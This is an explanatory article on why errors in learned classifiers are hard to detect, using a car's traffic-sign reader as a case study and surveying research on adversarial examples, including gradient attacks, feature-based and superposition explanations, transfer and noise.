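# Why AI errors are hard to detect and manage: adversarial fragility, uncertain performance and system-level failure

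## Errors, failures and learned classifiers

Most artificial-intelligence systems in use today get their behaviour from fitting a model to data, not from hand-written rules. A learned system of this kind can give the right output on nearly every case its makers try and then, without warning, give a wrong one on a case that looks no harder to a person. Its operators have to detect these errors, and they often have to prevent damage from errors nobody has noticed yet. Both tasks are harder than with ordinary software, partly because of how a learned model produces its outputs.

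A classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, is the easiest kind of model to follow. Many cars use one to read speed-limit signs. European Union law requires "intelligent speed assistance" in new vehicle types from July 2022 and in all new vehicles from July 2024 (Council of the European Union, 2021). This system prompts drivers to slow down when they are over the limit. The car can get the limit from a map, a camera or both, and it needs a classifier if it uses the camera.

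### From picture to label

A digital picture is a list of numbers. The program that won a 2011 contest in reading German traffic signs worked on pictures of 48 by 48 pixels with three colour values each, so 6,912 numbers per picture. A classifier is a formula that combines those numbers with a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, and produces one score for each class. The German contest had 43 classes of sign, hence 43 scores, and the label is simply the class with the highest score. Most networks also rescale the scores so that they are positive and add up to one. If z_k is the score for class k, the rescaled value is

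p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Engineers call this formula softmax, and they usually read the highest p as the classifier's confidence.

Training sets the model's weights. Developers collect example pictures labeled with the right class and choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on one example. A common choice is −ln p, where p is the value the model gave to the right class. A p of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a p of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average loss. Because it lowers only the average, training doesn't require the model to classify any particular picture correctly. A model that gives the right class 0.99 on ninety-nine pictures and 0.01 on the hundredth has an average loss of about 0.056, roughly the same as a model that gives the right class 0.945 on every picture.

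Each picture can be treated as a point in a space with 6,912 dimensions. The classifier gives every point the label with the highest score, which divides the space into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet and the top two scores are equal. The training data roughly fix the boundary near the training examples, but elsewhere it lies wherever the fitted formula happens to put it. A picture of a 50 sign can look normal and still lie very close to the region for 80. If someone searches for and finds a tiny change that moves it across the boundary, the changed picture is an adversarial example. There is also no region for "none of these" unless the makers add one. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier shown a picture of a fish. With only two classes, it labels the fish as a cat or a dog.

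Test accuracy is the share of pictures held back from training that a classifier labels correctly. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, reported the results of the German traffic-sign contest. They kept all pictures of each physical sign together in either the training set or the test set, to keep near-copies of the test pictures out of training. The winner, a committee of neural networks, labelled 99.46% of the 12,630 test pictures correctly. The best human scored 99.22%, and a group of 32 people averaged 98.84%.

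A score of 99.46% still leaves about 68 misclassified pictures, and confusing two speed limits lowers the score as much as confusing a deer warning with a bend warning. In their errors, most of the programs in the contest got the sign's general shape right but its content wrong, for example by reading one speed limit as another. A single right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of the winner's errors. In half of its pictures, overexposure had removed most of the yellow centre. People generally have no trouble recognising that sign because no other sign has its shape.

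That earlier contest used single, neatly cropped pictures. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes a sign reader running on a vehicle's own hardware, reports that labels still flicker from one video frame to the next under real driving conditions. It is also uncertain how far any test score carries over to roads and weather that the test pictures did not cover, a problem known as distribution shift.

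### Faults that sit in no line of code

Engineers had terms for faults, errors and failures long before cars used classifiers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Suppose a programmer types "greater than" in a speed check that needed "greater than or equal to". The fault stays dormant until a car travels at exactly the threshold speed. The program then stores a wrong value, which is an error. If that value reaches the dashboard, the system has failed.

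Many errors never cause a failure. Sometimes a spare component or a second calculation compensates for them, and Avižienis and colleagues note that builders can hardly avoid including some redundancy by accident. Sometimes the program overwrites the wrong value before anything uses it. The chain from fault to error to failure also repeats at every level, since one component's failure acts as a fault on the next component. A wrong label is a failure of the classifier taken alone, but for the car it is an error, a wrong value inside the system. The car fails only if it and its driver together do not do what they are meant to do. The car is the right level at which to assess harm.

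Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, applied the chain to a trained model. It begins with a limitation in the training data or the model's design, which leaves an insufficiency in the trained model, such as a misplaced decision boundary for overexposed pictures. The insufficiency has no effect until an input triggers it. The model then gives a wrong output, and the system can do something unsafe if later steps do not compensate.

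The fault behind a learned classifier's error is often hard to locate. The code that multiplies pixels by weights does what its programmers intended, and usually no single number in the long table of weights is the mistake. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists data collection, model design, training and implementation as stages at which a fault can enter. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) gives the example of a model that will not be accurate in below-freezing weather because it has no training data from such weather.

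*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the car industry's functional-safety standard, argued that the standard's existing failure analysis should still apply to neural networks, because a fault in the network's layout, learning algorithm or training set can only raise the error rate. The network then gives an incorrect output for some input, which is how most ordinary software fails too. That seems right about the form of the failure, but engineers do such an analysis to trace a failure back to something they can repair, and they cannot tell from a higher error rate which inputs will go wrong or what to change. Burton argues more convincingly that established software methods suit the platforms that train and run the model but do poorly with limitations inside the model.

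### Why a wrong answer raises no alarm

Ordinary programs can fail quietly, but they also have plenty of ways to fail loudly. If a program divides by zero or tries to open a missing file, the computer cannot carry out the instruction and raises an exception, a signal that halts the program or passes control to code written for the emergency. A classifier that labels a 30 sign as 80 carries out the same kind of multiplications and additions as it does for a correct label, and every one of them succeeds. The result is a class from the list, in the right format, perhaps with a high confidence attached. An error that triggers no alarm, crash or low confidence score is a silent error. (Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for something quite different, a system that stops delivering any output at all, which is much easier to notice.)

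Detecting a silent error requires a mechanism that checks whether the output is correct. For a sign reader, that mechanism would need its own information about what is on the sign. If engineers had a fully dependable source of that information, they would have used it instead of the classifier.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules for speed assistance, specifies when a warning light must come on. It must come on for electrically detectable failures, for conditions such as an obscured sensor, and for any other failure that keeps the system from meeting its performance requirements. To meet those requirements, the system must give the correct speed limit over at least 90% of the distance in a road test, and over at least 80% on each type of road. A car can therefore misread an occasional sign and still meet the requirements.

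No alarm sounds when a classifier errs because there is no complete specification to check its output against. Someone testing tax software can compare it with the tax code. A sign reader has a specification for only half of its task. The Commission's regulation includes a catalogue of each member state's speed-limit signs, and the law defines what a 30 sign means. But nobody has written down which of all the possible lists of 6,912 numbers are pictures of a 30 sign, which is the reason for using a classifier at all. Burton says the training data stand in for the specification, and he considers a complete one infeasible for all but the most trivial uses. Even "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, from how far away the car must detect one, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate.

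Engineers can still write down something weaker, which Burton calls a safety contract:

for all inputs i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Whenever the assumptions A hold for an input i, the output of the system M must meet the guarantee G. Nobody can check this for every possible picture, so the safety case uses a probability instead, P(G | A) ≥ c, where c is the lowest acceptable success rate. The Commission's 90% rule has roughly this form, but it measures distance driven rather than inputs. Its assumptions include an undamaged and uncovered sign, a clear view for at least one second, and no fog or heavy rain. Such a contract limits how often errors may happen but doesn't help anyone recognise one.

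### One sign reader, two misread signs

The classifier is one of several components in the car's system. A camera films the road, and the classifier labels the sign in each frame. As the car approaches a sign, a tracker combines the labels for that sign. Planning software then uses the combined result to control the car's speed or issue speed warnings. The driver watches the road and can overrule the planner.

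The tracker in *Beyond Benchmarks* stores recent labels with their confidence values and uses a weighted vote to favour the label with the most total confidence. Once a label has enough support, the tracker locks it and changes it only if there is sufficient evidence against it. Groß (2023) found that combining frames can raise accuracy in traffic-sign recognition (*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*).

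Suppose the car passes a 50 sign and the classifier labels seven frames. It labels five as 50, with a confidence of 0.9 each, and two that were blurred by a bump in the road as 80, with 0.7 each. Adding up the confidences gives a vote of 4.5 to 1.4, so the planner receives 50 and nobody learns of the two errors.

In another case, the car approaches a 30 sign at the edge of a village, with low sun glaring off the sign. The classifier reads the first five frames as 80, at 0.8 each, and the tracker locks 80. In the last two frames the car is close enough for the classifier to read 30, at 0.9 each, but two frames are too few to undo the lock. The tracker, which prevented an error at the 50 sign, now keeps the wrong label despite correct readings. The driver is doing 50 and looking at a cyclist. The speed warning sounds only above the locked limit of 80, so the driver gets no warning, and the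 car enters the village at 50 and hits a child it could have avoided at 30.

The two cases differ in whether the frames fail together, since a bump spoils a frame or two while glare can spoil every frame of an approach. According to Avižienis and colleagues, redundancy protects a system to the extent that the redundant parts fail independently. The German contest suggests that frames can fail together, because the winner misclassified half the pictures of the overexposed sign even though it was a committee of several networks.

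The driver is the last check, but can correct some errors more easily than others. The European Commission requires that a driver can override automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator harder, and it leaves the driver responsible for keeping to the real limit. Overriding works well if the system misreads an 80 sign as a 30. If it misreads a 30 as an 80, it does not intervene, so the driver has nothing to override and the only clue is the wrong number on the dashboard. Whether one attributes a resulting accident to the classifier, the tracker or the driver depends on one's model of how accidents happen.

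### Preventing, detecting and limiting

"Handling" AI errors can mean any of four activities, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. *Tutorial* (2019), an overview of safe and reliable machine learning, distinguishes preventing failures from identifying them when they occur. Detection is worth dividing further by whether it comes in time.

Preventing an error means making the wrong label less likely, for instance by photographing more signs in low sun and retraining the classifier. Detecting it before it takes effect means catching this particular reading of 80 while the planner can still ignore it. An up-to-date map that gives 30 for the same road would be enough to reveal the conflict. The Commission already requires displays to show similar doubt, with a dedicated signal when the system has no limit available and a question mark beside any limit it only assumes.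 A designer could arguably display a conflict between camera and map in the same way.

Detecting the error afterwards is too late to help the child in the village, but it can help the next child if the picture is added to the training data. There is little evidence for identifying such errors. The Commission had manufacturers report how much of the time or distance drivers overrode the limit the system perceived, but drivers may override a correct limit simply to go faster. For privacy reasons, the rules also restrict what a car may record about individual cases of speeding.

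A safeguard can limit the harm from an error without detecting the error. The Commission caps braking by automatic speed control at 3 metres per second squared, so a car that misreads a motorway sign as a 30 limit slows down gradually instead of making an emergency stop in front of a lorry.

The tracker's vote stops errors from taking effect but does not report them. Avižienis and colleagues call this masking, and they warn that it can hide a gradual and eventually fatal loss of redundancy. Dirt building up on a sensor, one of the slow changes that the National Academies describe, could cause this kind of hidden loss in a sign reader. As the lens gets dirtier, the wrong frames increase from one in seven to two and then three, while the dashboard still shows the right limit. At four in seven it shows the wrong one, and the maintenance record has no entry to explain why. Practical designs therefore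 tend to pair masking with detection, which in this car could simply mean counting the frames the tracker outvotes.

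## How a small change flips a classification

To find out how close a normal-looking picture lies to the decision boundary, researchers need a way to measure distance between pictures and a way to search for the boundary without trying every possible picture. They had both by 2017, and neither requires tools beyond those used to train a network. Explaining why the boundary lies so close is harder, and researchers still disagree about it.

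### Measuring a small change

Let x be the list of numbers in a picture, f(x) the label the classifier gives it, and δ a list of changes, one for each number. If f(x) is the right label, then x + δ is an adversarial example when

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single number measuring their size. The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, is the largest change an attacker may make. An attack is targeted if the changed picture must get one particular wrong label, such as 80, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

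Most research measures the size of a change to an image with one of two norms. The l∞ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest change to any single number, max |δ_i|, where δ_i is the change to the i-th number. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ δ_i²). Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1. Changing all 6,912 numbers of a traffic-sign picture by 0.01 gives an l∞ size of 0.01 and an l2 size of about 0.83. Changing only one number, by 0.83, gives the same l2 size but an l∞ size of 0.83. A small l∞ limit therefore allows a faint change to every pixel, while an l2 limit also lets the attacker make large changes to a few pixels.

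Neither norm measures how different two images look to a person. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values, but hardly anyone would notice. The definition also assumes that x + δ has the same correct label as x, which is safe for a tiny ε but less safe as ε grows.

### From malware filters to a panda

The first people to worry about such changes worked on spam and malware, where attackers edit the input to get it past the classifier. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) describes an attack on programs that sort files into malicious and legitimate. Such a program computes a score g(x) and calls the file malicious if the score is above zero. The attacker wants the lowest score reachable within a set distance of the original file. The method uses the gradient of g, a list of how fast the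 score changes as each input number increases. It changes the file slightly in the direction that lowers the score, recomputes the gradient and repeats. If a step goes past the allowed distance, the method moves the file back to the limit.

The researchers designed their attack to produce a wrong answer with high confidence, because a defender could undo a narrow crossing of the boundary by shifting the threshold a little. They also found that following the score downhill can lead far from any training data, where the score is more or less arbitrary, so they added a term that pulls the attack towards known legitimate files. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the experiments, says that attacks on the neural networks mostly failed without this term and mostly succeeded with it when the attacker knew the model. The report also describes their demonstration on handwriting,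 in which a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, classified an obvious 3 as a 7.

Deep image classifiers have the same weakness. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the change with the smallest l2 size that would produce a chosen wrong label. They could not compute it exactly, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimiser that needs many passes through the network for each picture. For every network and sample they tried, they found a barely visible change that produced a wrong label. In their best-known figure, the network labels several ordinary photographs "ostrich" after such changes.

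Szegedy and colleagues also compared adversarial changes with random noise. They used MNIST, a standard set of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Changes of about 0.06 designed to fool the network reduced its accuracy to zero. They guessed that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered densely through the space of pictures, much as the rational numbers lie among the real numbers, so that one is always nearby but random sampling almost never hits it.

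A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which contains what became the field's standard illustration. They took a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and moved each pixel value up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit picture file can store. GoogLeNet then gave the picture a different label. They also argued that the pockets do not exist and that the cause is much more ordinary.

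### Ten thousand small nudges

Their argument starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and answers 50 if the total is positive and 80 if it is negative. An attacker who can change each input by 0.01 lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each change lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so all 10,000 together lower it by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0.

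If the direction of each change is instead random, the contributions have the same size as before but mostly cancel. A sum of n random signs typically has a magnitude of about √n, so the score moves by about 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The aimed change moves the score a hundred times as far, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. For n inputs with weights of typical size m, an aimed change moves the score by about εmn and a random one by about εm√n. Both changes have an l∞ size of ε, however many inputs there are.

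In a two-class model like this one, a score of 0.5 corresponds to 62% confidence, so the attack's shift of 1.0 takes the classifier from 62% confidence in the right label to 62% confidence in the wrong one. With weights of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the same change to the picture moves the score by 10, enough to go from 99.3% confidence in the right label to 99.3% confidence in the wrong one. Pixel changes of the same size but with random signs would still move the score by only about 0.1.

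This is also why random noise is a poor way to find adversarial examples or train against them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise added and then attacked them. The error rates were 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

The sum leaves one thing open, which is how high the score was to begin with. If a clean picture lined up with the weights as neatly as the attack does, inputs of about 0.5 would give a score of 50, and a push of 1.0 would achieve nothing. A linear classifier is fragile only if real pictures line up with its weights badly, so that the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel and the decision depends on a small remainder. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that, but experiments suggest it is common. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, a linear model that told 3s from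 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after an aimed change of 0.25 per pixel. (People can still read the digits after a change of that size, because MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or blank paper.)

### One step, then many

A neural network isn't linear, but it has a gradient at every picture. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and leaves the pictures alone. The fast gradient sign method holds the weights θ fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the picture instead:

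δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the training loss and y is the right label. The attacker runs the picture through the network once to get the loss, then runs the calculation backwards to get the gradient, which shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. Using only the sign of the gradient, the attacker brightens each pixel that would raise the loss by ε and darkens the rest by ε. An l∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so there is no reason to change any pixel by less than the full ε. For a truly linear model, this is the most damaging change possible within that budget. For an l2 budget, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* gives a variant that rescales the gradient's length but keeps its proportions.

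A single step can make a network misclassify most images. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues caused a network of a type then popular to misclassify 89.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 87.15% and the average confidence 96.6% with ε = 0.1. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports error rates of 63 to 69%. These are silent errors, because a rule that rejects low-confidence answers would let nearly all of them through.

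The gradient at x only describes the slope at x, though. If the surface bends on the way, one long step can miss an error that several short steps would find. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the many-step version the standard attack. It goes by the name of projected gradient descent, or PGD, although in this form it climbs:

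xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

L is again the loss, α is the length of one step, and Π is the projection, which moves a picture that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it. With an l∞ budget that only means clipping. A typical run goes like this:

1. Start from the original picture plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
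3. Clip each pixel to within ε of its original value, and to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Go back to step 2 until the set number of steps is up.
5. Repeat the whole run from other random starts and keep the worst result.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a study of how such runs unfold, used twenty steps, a step length (α) of a quarter of ε and three starts. If ε is 0.03, α is 0.0075. A pixel that starts at 0.50 reaches 0.53 after four steps and stays there if the gradient keeps pointing towards a brighter value. If the gradient changes sign along the way because other pixels have moved, the pixel reverses direction, which is impossible with the single-step method, and still has enough steps to reach 0.47.

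An attack that increases the loss step by step can stop at a point that is only the highest nearby. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several pictures. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. So small changes in a great many directions can make the model misclassify a vulnerable picture, and an attacker doesn't need luck to find one. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the restarts could still have missed a rare point with a much higher loss.

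### Is the network too linear?

If near-linearity explains adversarial examples, then a single step in a straight line should usually be enough to fool a model, models with no hidden layers should be fragile too, and a model that responds less linearly should be safer. Goodfellow and colleagues found evidence for all three predictions. The simplest linear classifiers failed as badly as deep networks. When a digit was changed steadily along the attack direction, the scores changed almost linearly and the wrong label persisted over a long stretch, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples occur only in small, isolated pockets. A network built from units that respond only near a learned centre still misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%, which signalled that the answers were unreliable.

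Near-linear scores also keep growing as a picture moves away from the training data. When given pictures of pure random noise, an ordinary network assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with more than 50% confidence, and its confidence in those answers averaged 92.8%. A classifier with no "none of these" category can therefore be confident about pictures that belong to no category, rather than merely undecided.

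*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this linear explanation as the accepted view. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly on a common type of network, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The output of such a network is exactly linear within small regions and changes slope from one region to the next. The paper computed these regions along the line from a picture to its fast-gradient version. The strict linear account requires both pictures to lie in the same region, but they did not, and the line crossed more regions than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption.

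That conclusion is right about the strict version, but it doesn't rule out a looser one, because neighbouring facets can have nearly the same slope, and a surface with many facets can be close to flat. Goodfellow's straight-line scores are hard to explain without this near-linearity. However, Mądry and colleagues also found successful changes that point partly against the gradient at the original picture, and the link with that gradient weakened as the budget grew. Near-linearity explains why an attack that takes little computation works so often, but it doesn't account for every adversarial example or explain why training produces weights that align so poorly with real pictures.

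### Fragile before any training

Networks may be fragile partly because they start out that way, before any training. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved this for convolutional networks, the type most used for pictures, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. The networks in their proof have random weights, as a real network does just before training, and sort inputs into two classes by whether the output is positive or negative. For an input x of d numbers, most of them not close to zero, a single gradient step has at least a 95% probability of reaching an input with the opposite label, at an l2 distance of the order of ‖x‖/√d. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528, so √d is about 388. The l2 size of the change is then about 1/388 that of the picture, up to a constant factor that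 depends on the network's design. No attack can do much better in general, because even a random linear classifier requires a change of that order.

The proof uses three facts, each of which holds with high probability: the network's output on x is at most some constant a, its slope at x is at least some constant C, and the slope changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from x. The slope therefore stays at least 2C/3 over that distance, so moving downhill from x by 2a/C lowers the output by at least 4a/3. This is more than a, so a positive output becomes negative. The third fact means that the network is nearly linear at this scale. It holds for large inputs because the gradient spreads over so many numbers that no single one matters much.

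The theorem therefore supports the linear explanation more than it competes with it, and the square root is the same one as in the sum with 10,000 inputs. But it explains less about trained networks, because it covers networks with random weights, which have not learned any correct answers. Training moves the outputs for training pictures away from zero, and the theorem does not show whether this widens the safe distance enough. It also assumes a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen too much from one to the next, and smooth units. This last assumption excludes the facet-forming units above, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for them too. Earlier theorems cover facet-forming units in networks without the convolutional structure.

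### Patterns that people do not use

Geometry treats the attack direction as meaningless. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that it often has a meaning, just not one that people can see. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

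E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if that stays true when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label, but a small change to the input can remove or reverse that link. Suppose a classifier is trained on pictures of speed-limit signs, and the signs for 50 carry a faint grain, with brightness varying by 0.01, while the signs for 80 carry none. The grain then predicts the label. An attacker who can change the brightness by up to 0.01 can remove the grain from one sign and add it to another without any driver seeing a difference. Training lowers the loss using whatever predicts the label, so nothing in it favors the digits over the grain.

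Their main experiment tested whether real attacks exploit such features. They took each picture in the CIFAR-10 training set, picked a new class for it, changed it slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it that class, and then relabelled it to match. A photograph that still obviously showed a dog might now be labelled "cat", so to a person the whole training set looked wrongly labelled. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures, and it did well when tested on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

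The new classifier had never seen a picture whose visible content matched its label, so whatever it learned about cats must have come from the small changes. A second version made the test harder by using a fixed rule to choose the new class instead of choosing it at random, so that, for example, every dog was labelled a cat. A classifier that learned from visible shapes would then call every test dog a cat, but the new classifier was again much more accurate than that. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got the same outcome.

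This result is hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial changes are only accidents of high-dimensional geometry, because a network should learn nothing about real photographs from an accident in another network's weights. But the experiment shows only that some adversarial examples exploit predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues say so in a footnote, and mention that another researcher had built adversarial examples from which a new model learns nothing useful.

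Crawford and colleagues distinguished the two kinds by training four more copies of the attacked network, identical except for their random starting weights, and comparing the copies' average output before and after the attack. If the average shifts about as much as it would between clean photographs of the two classes, the attack has changed something that all the copies use. If it hardly moves, the attack exploits what they call an adversarial bug, a blind spot in one particular set of weights. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts also undo most bugs. After these changes, ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while examples built specifically to fool one network and not its copies kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the right label 85.7% of the time.

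Whether a successful adversarial example is a bug or uses predictive patterns depends partly on ε, the limit on how much the attacker can change the input. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of successful examples were bugs when ε was small, but above a certain ε most used predictive patterns. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two. Their test assumes that separately trained copies of the model end up with similar decision boundaries.

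Another of the 2019 results has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues edited the training pictures to keep only what an attack-resistant model used, and ordinary training on the edited set produced a fairly resistant classifier. But Crawford and colleagues found that a model trained this way got only 2.0% of attacked pictures right at an l∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for a model trained directly on attacked pictures, and that non-robust features remained in the edited set. Filtering the data evidently doesn't remove the weakness, and the filtering is hard to check by eye because the patterns are invisible.

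### Many features, few neurons

A more recent proposal is that the cause lies in how the network represents features. Researchers who study what individual neurons do often assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most pictures, the network can represent many more by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Each active feature then slightly activates the ones it overlaps with. The network can learn to filter out this interference when only a few features are active at once.

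An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of forty others, and the attack raises each of those forty by 0.05. The feature then receives an unwanted activation of 40 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.2, although each of the forty contributes only 0.005. Small contributions add up as they do in the linear sum, but one or more layers deeper in the network, and the error can grow from layer to layer.

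Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack, using toy networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often features were present. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip at the point where features share a neuron in opposed pairs. Training the toy networks on attacked inputs, in turn, reduced superposition, and networks without this training had about twice as much interference between features.

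Experiments on ResNet18, a real image network, could test only whether training against attacks reduces superposition, not whether reducing superposition makes the network harder to attack, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network. Nobody can measure it directly either, so Gorton and Lewis trained a second network to break ResNet18's activity down into separate features. This worked better on versions of ResNet18 trained to resist attacks, which is what less superposition would produce. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other cause, but the measure is still indirect.

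Some of the oldest results are hard to explain if superposition is the only cause. The linear classifiers that failed in 2013 and 2014 connect pixels directly to classes, so they have no hidden neurons for features to share. Superposition could still explain much of the additional fragility of deep networks. It also offers a reason why making a network more resistant seems to reduce its accuracy, since a network without superposition has room for fewer features. Gorton and Lewis think it can explain the relabelling experiment as well, because the interfering features are themselves useful.

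These explanations conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In all of them, the attacker aligns many small contributions so that they add up. They differ on what those contributions are, and experiments so far point to a mixture that varies with the model and the size of the change the attacker is allowed to make.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another trained separately, which researchers call transfer. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves of 30,000 and trained a network on each. They then made adversarial examples for the first network and showed them to the second. At the smallest size that fooled the first network, only 5.9% fooled the second, not much more than the 2.4% error rate with random noise of the same size. When they increased the size of the same changes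 from about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size still caused only 2.7%. It seems that the direction of a change transfers better than its exact size, and that the second network's boundary lies a little further in the same direction.

The two networks had no training picture in common, so memorised quirks of the training set cannot explain this. On the linear account, different models learn similar weights from the same kind of data, so a change that raises one model's loss will usually raise another's. The account also predicts that the models will tend to give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images to fool a deep network, then ran them through a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same digit 84.6% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by shared non-robust features.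 The two accounts are compatible, since predictive patterns in the data would make the weights similar. Neither covers the bugs, which by construction do not transfer.

Because attacks transfer between models, an attacker doesn't need access to the target model. Biggio and colleagues described a procedure for this in 2013. The attacker collects similar data, has the target system label it if the system answers queries, trains a substitute model on the labeled data, and attacks the substitute.

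Using a committee of networks, as the winner of the German traffic-sign contest did, works well against ordinary mistakes but gives little protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues built a committee of twelve networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. Examples aimed at a single member still gave the whole committee an error rate of 87.9%, because the other members usually failed too and so could not outvote it. Examples aimed at all twelve gave 91.1%.

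### Errors in noise and errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples follow from the ordinary mistakes classifiers make on grainy pictures. They are therefore relevant even to a camera that nobody is trying to fool.

Take a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels that the classifier gets right, and add random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 to each of its 150,528 numbers. Suppose the classifier then errs on 1% of the noisy versions, and suppose the decision boundary near the picture is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it. That part is a single random number with a standard deviation of 0.1, however many pixels there are. It exceeds the distance to the boundary 1% of the time, and a normal variable goes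 beyond 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the boundary must be 0.23 away. In general, for an error rate μ,

distance to the nearest error = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33.

The noise has a typical l2 length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. Nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary and doesn't affect the classification. So a classifier that is correct on 99% of random changes of length 39 still has an error at distance 0.23, about 167 times closer. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers alters each by 0.0006, less than a sixth of the smallest step in an 8-bit file.

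Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the flat-boundary rule predicts the distance to the nearest error. For pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they measured how much noise produced 1% errors, then used the PGD attack to search for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the prediction, but the rule can still mislead for a single picture. For a panda photograph, the rule used the errors labeled "miniature poodle" in noise to predict a boundary at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found that label at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, the attack found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

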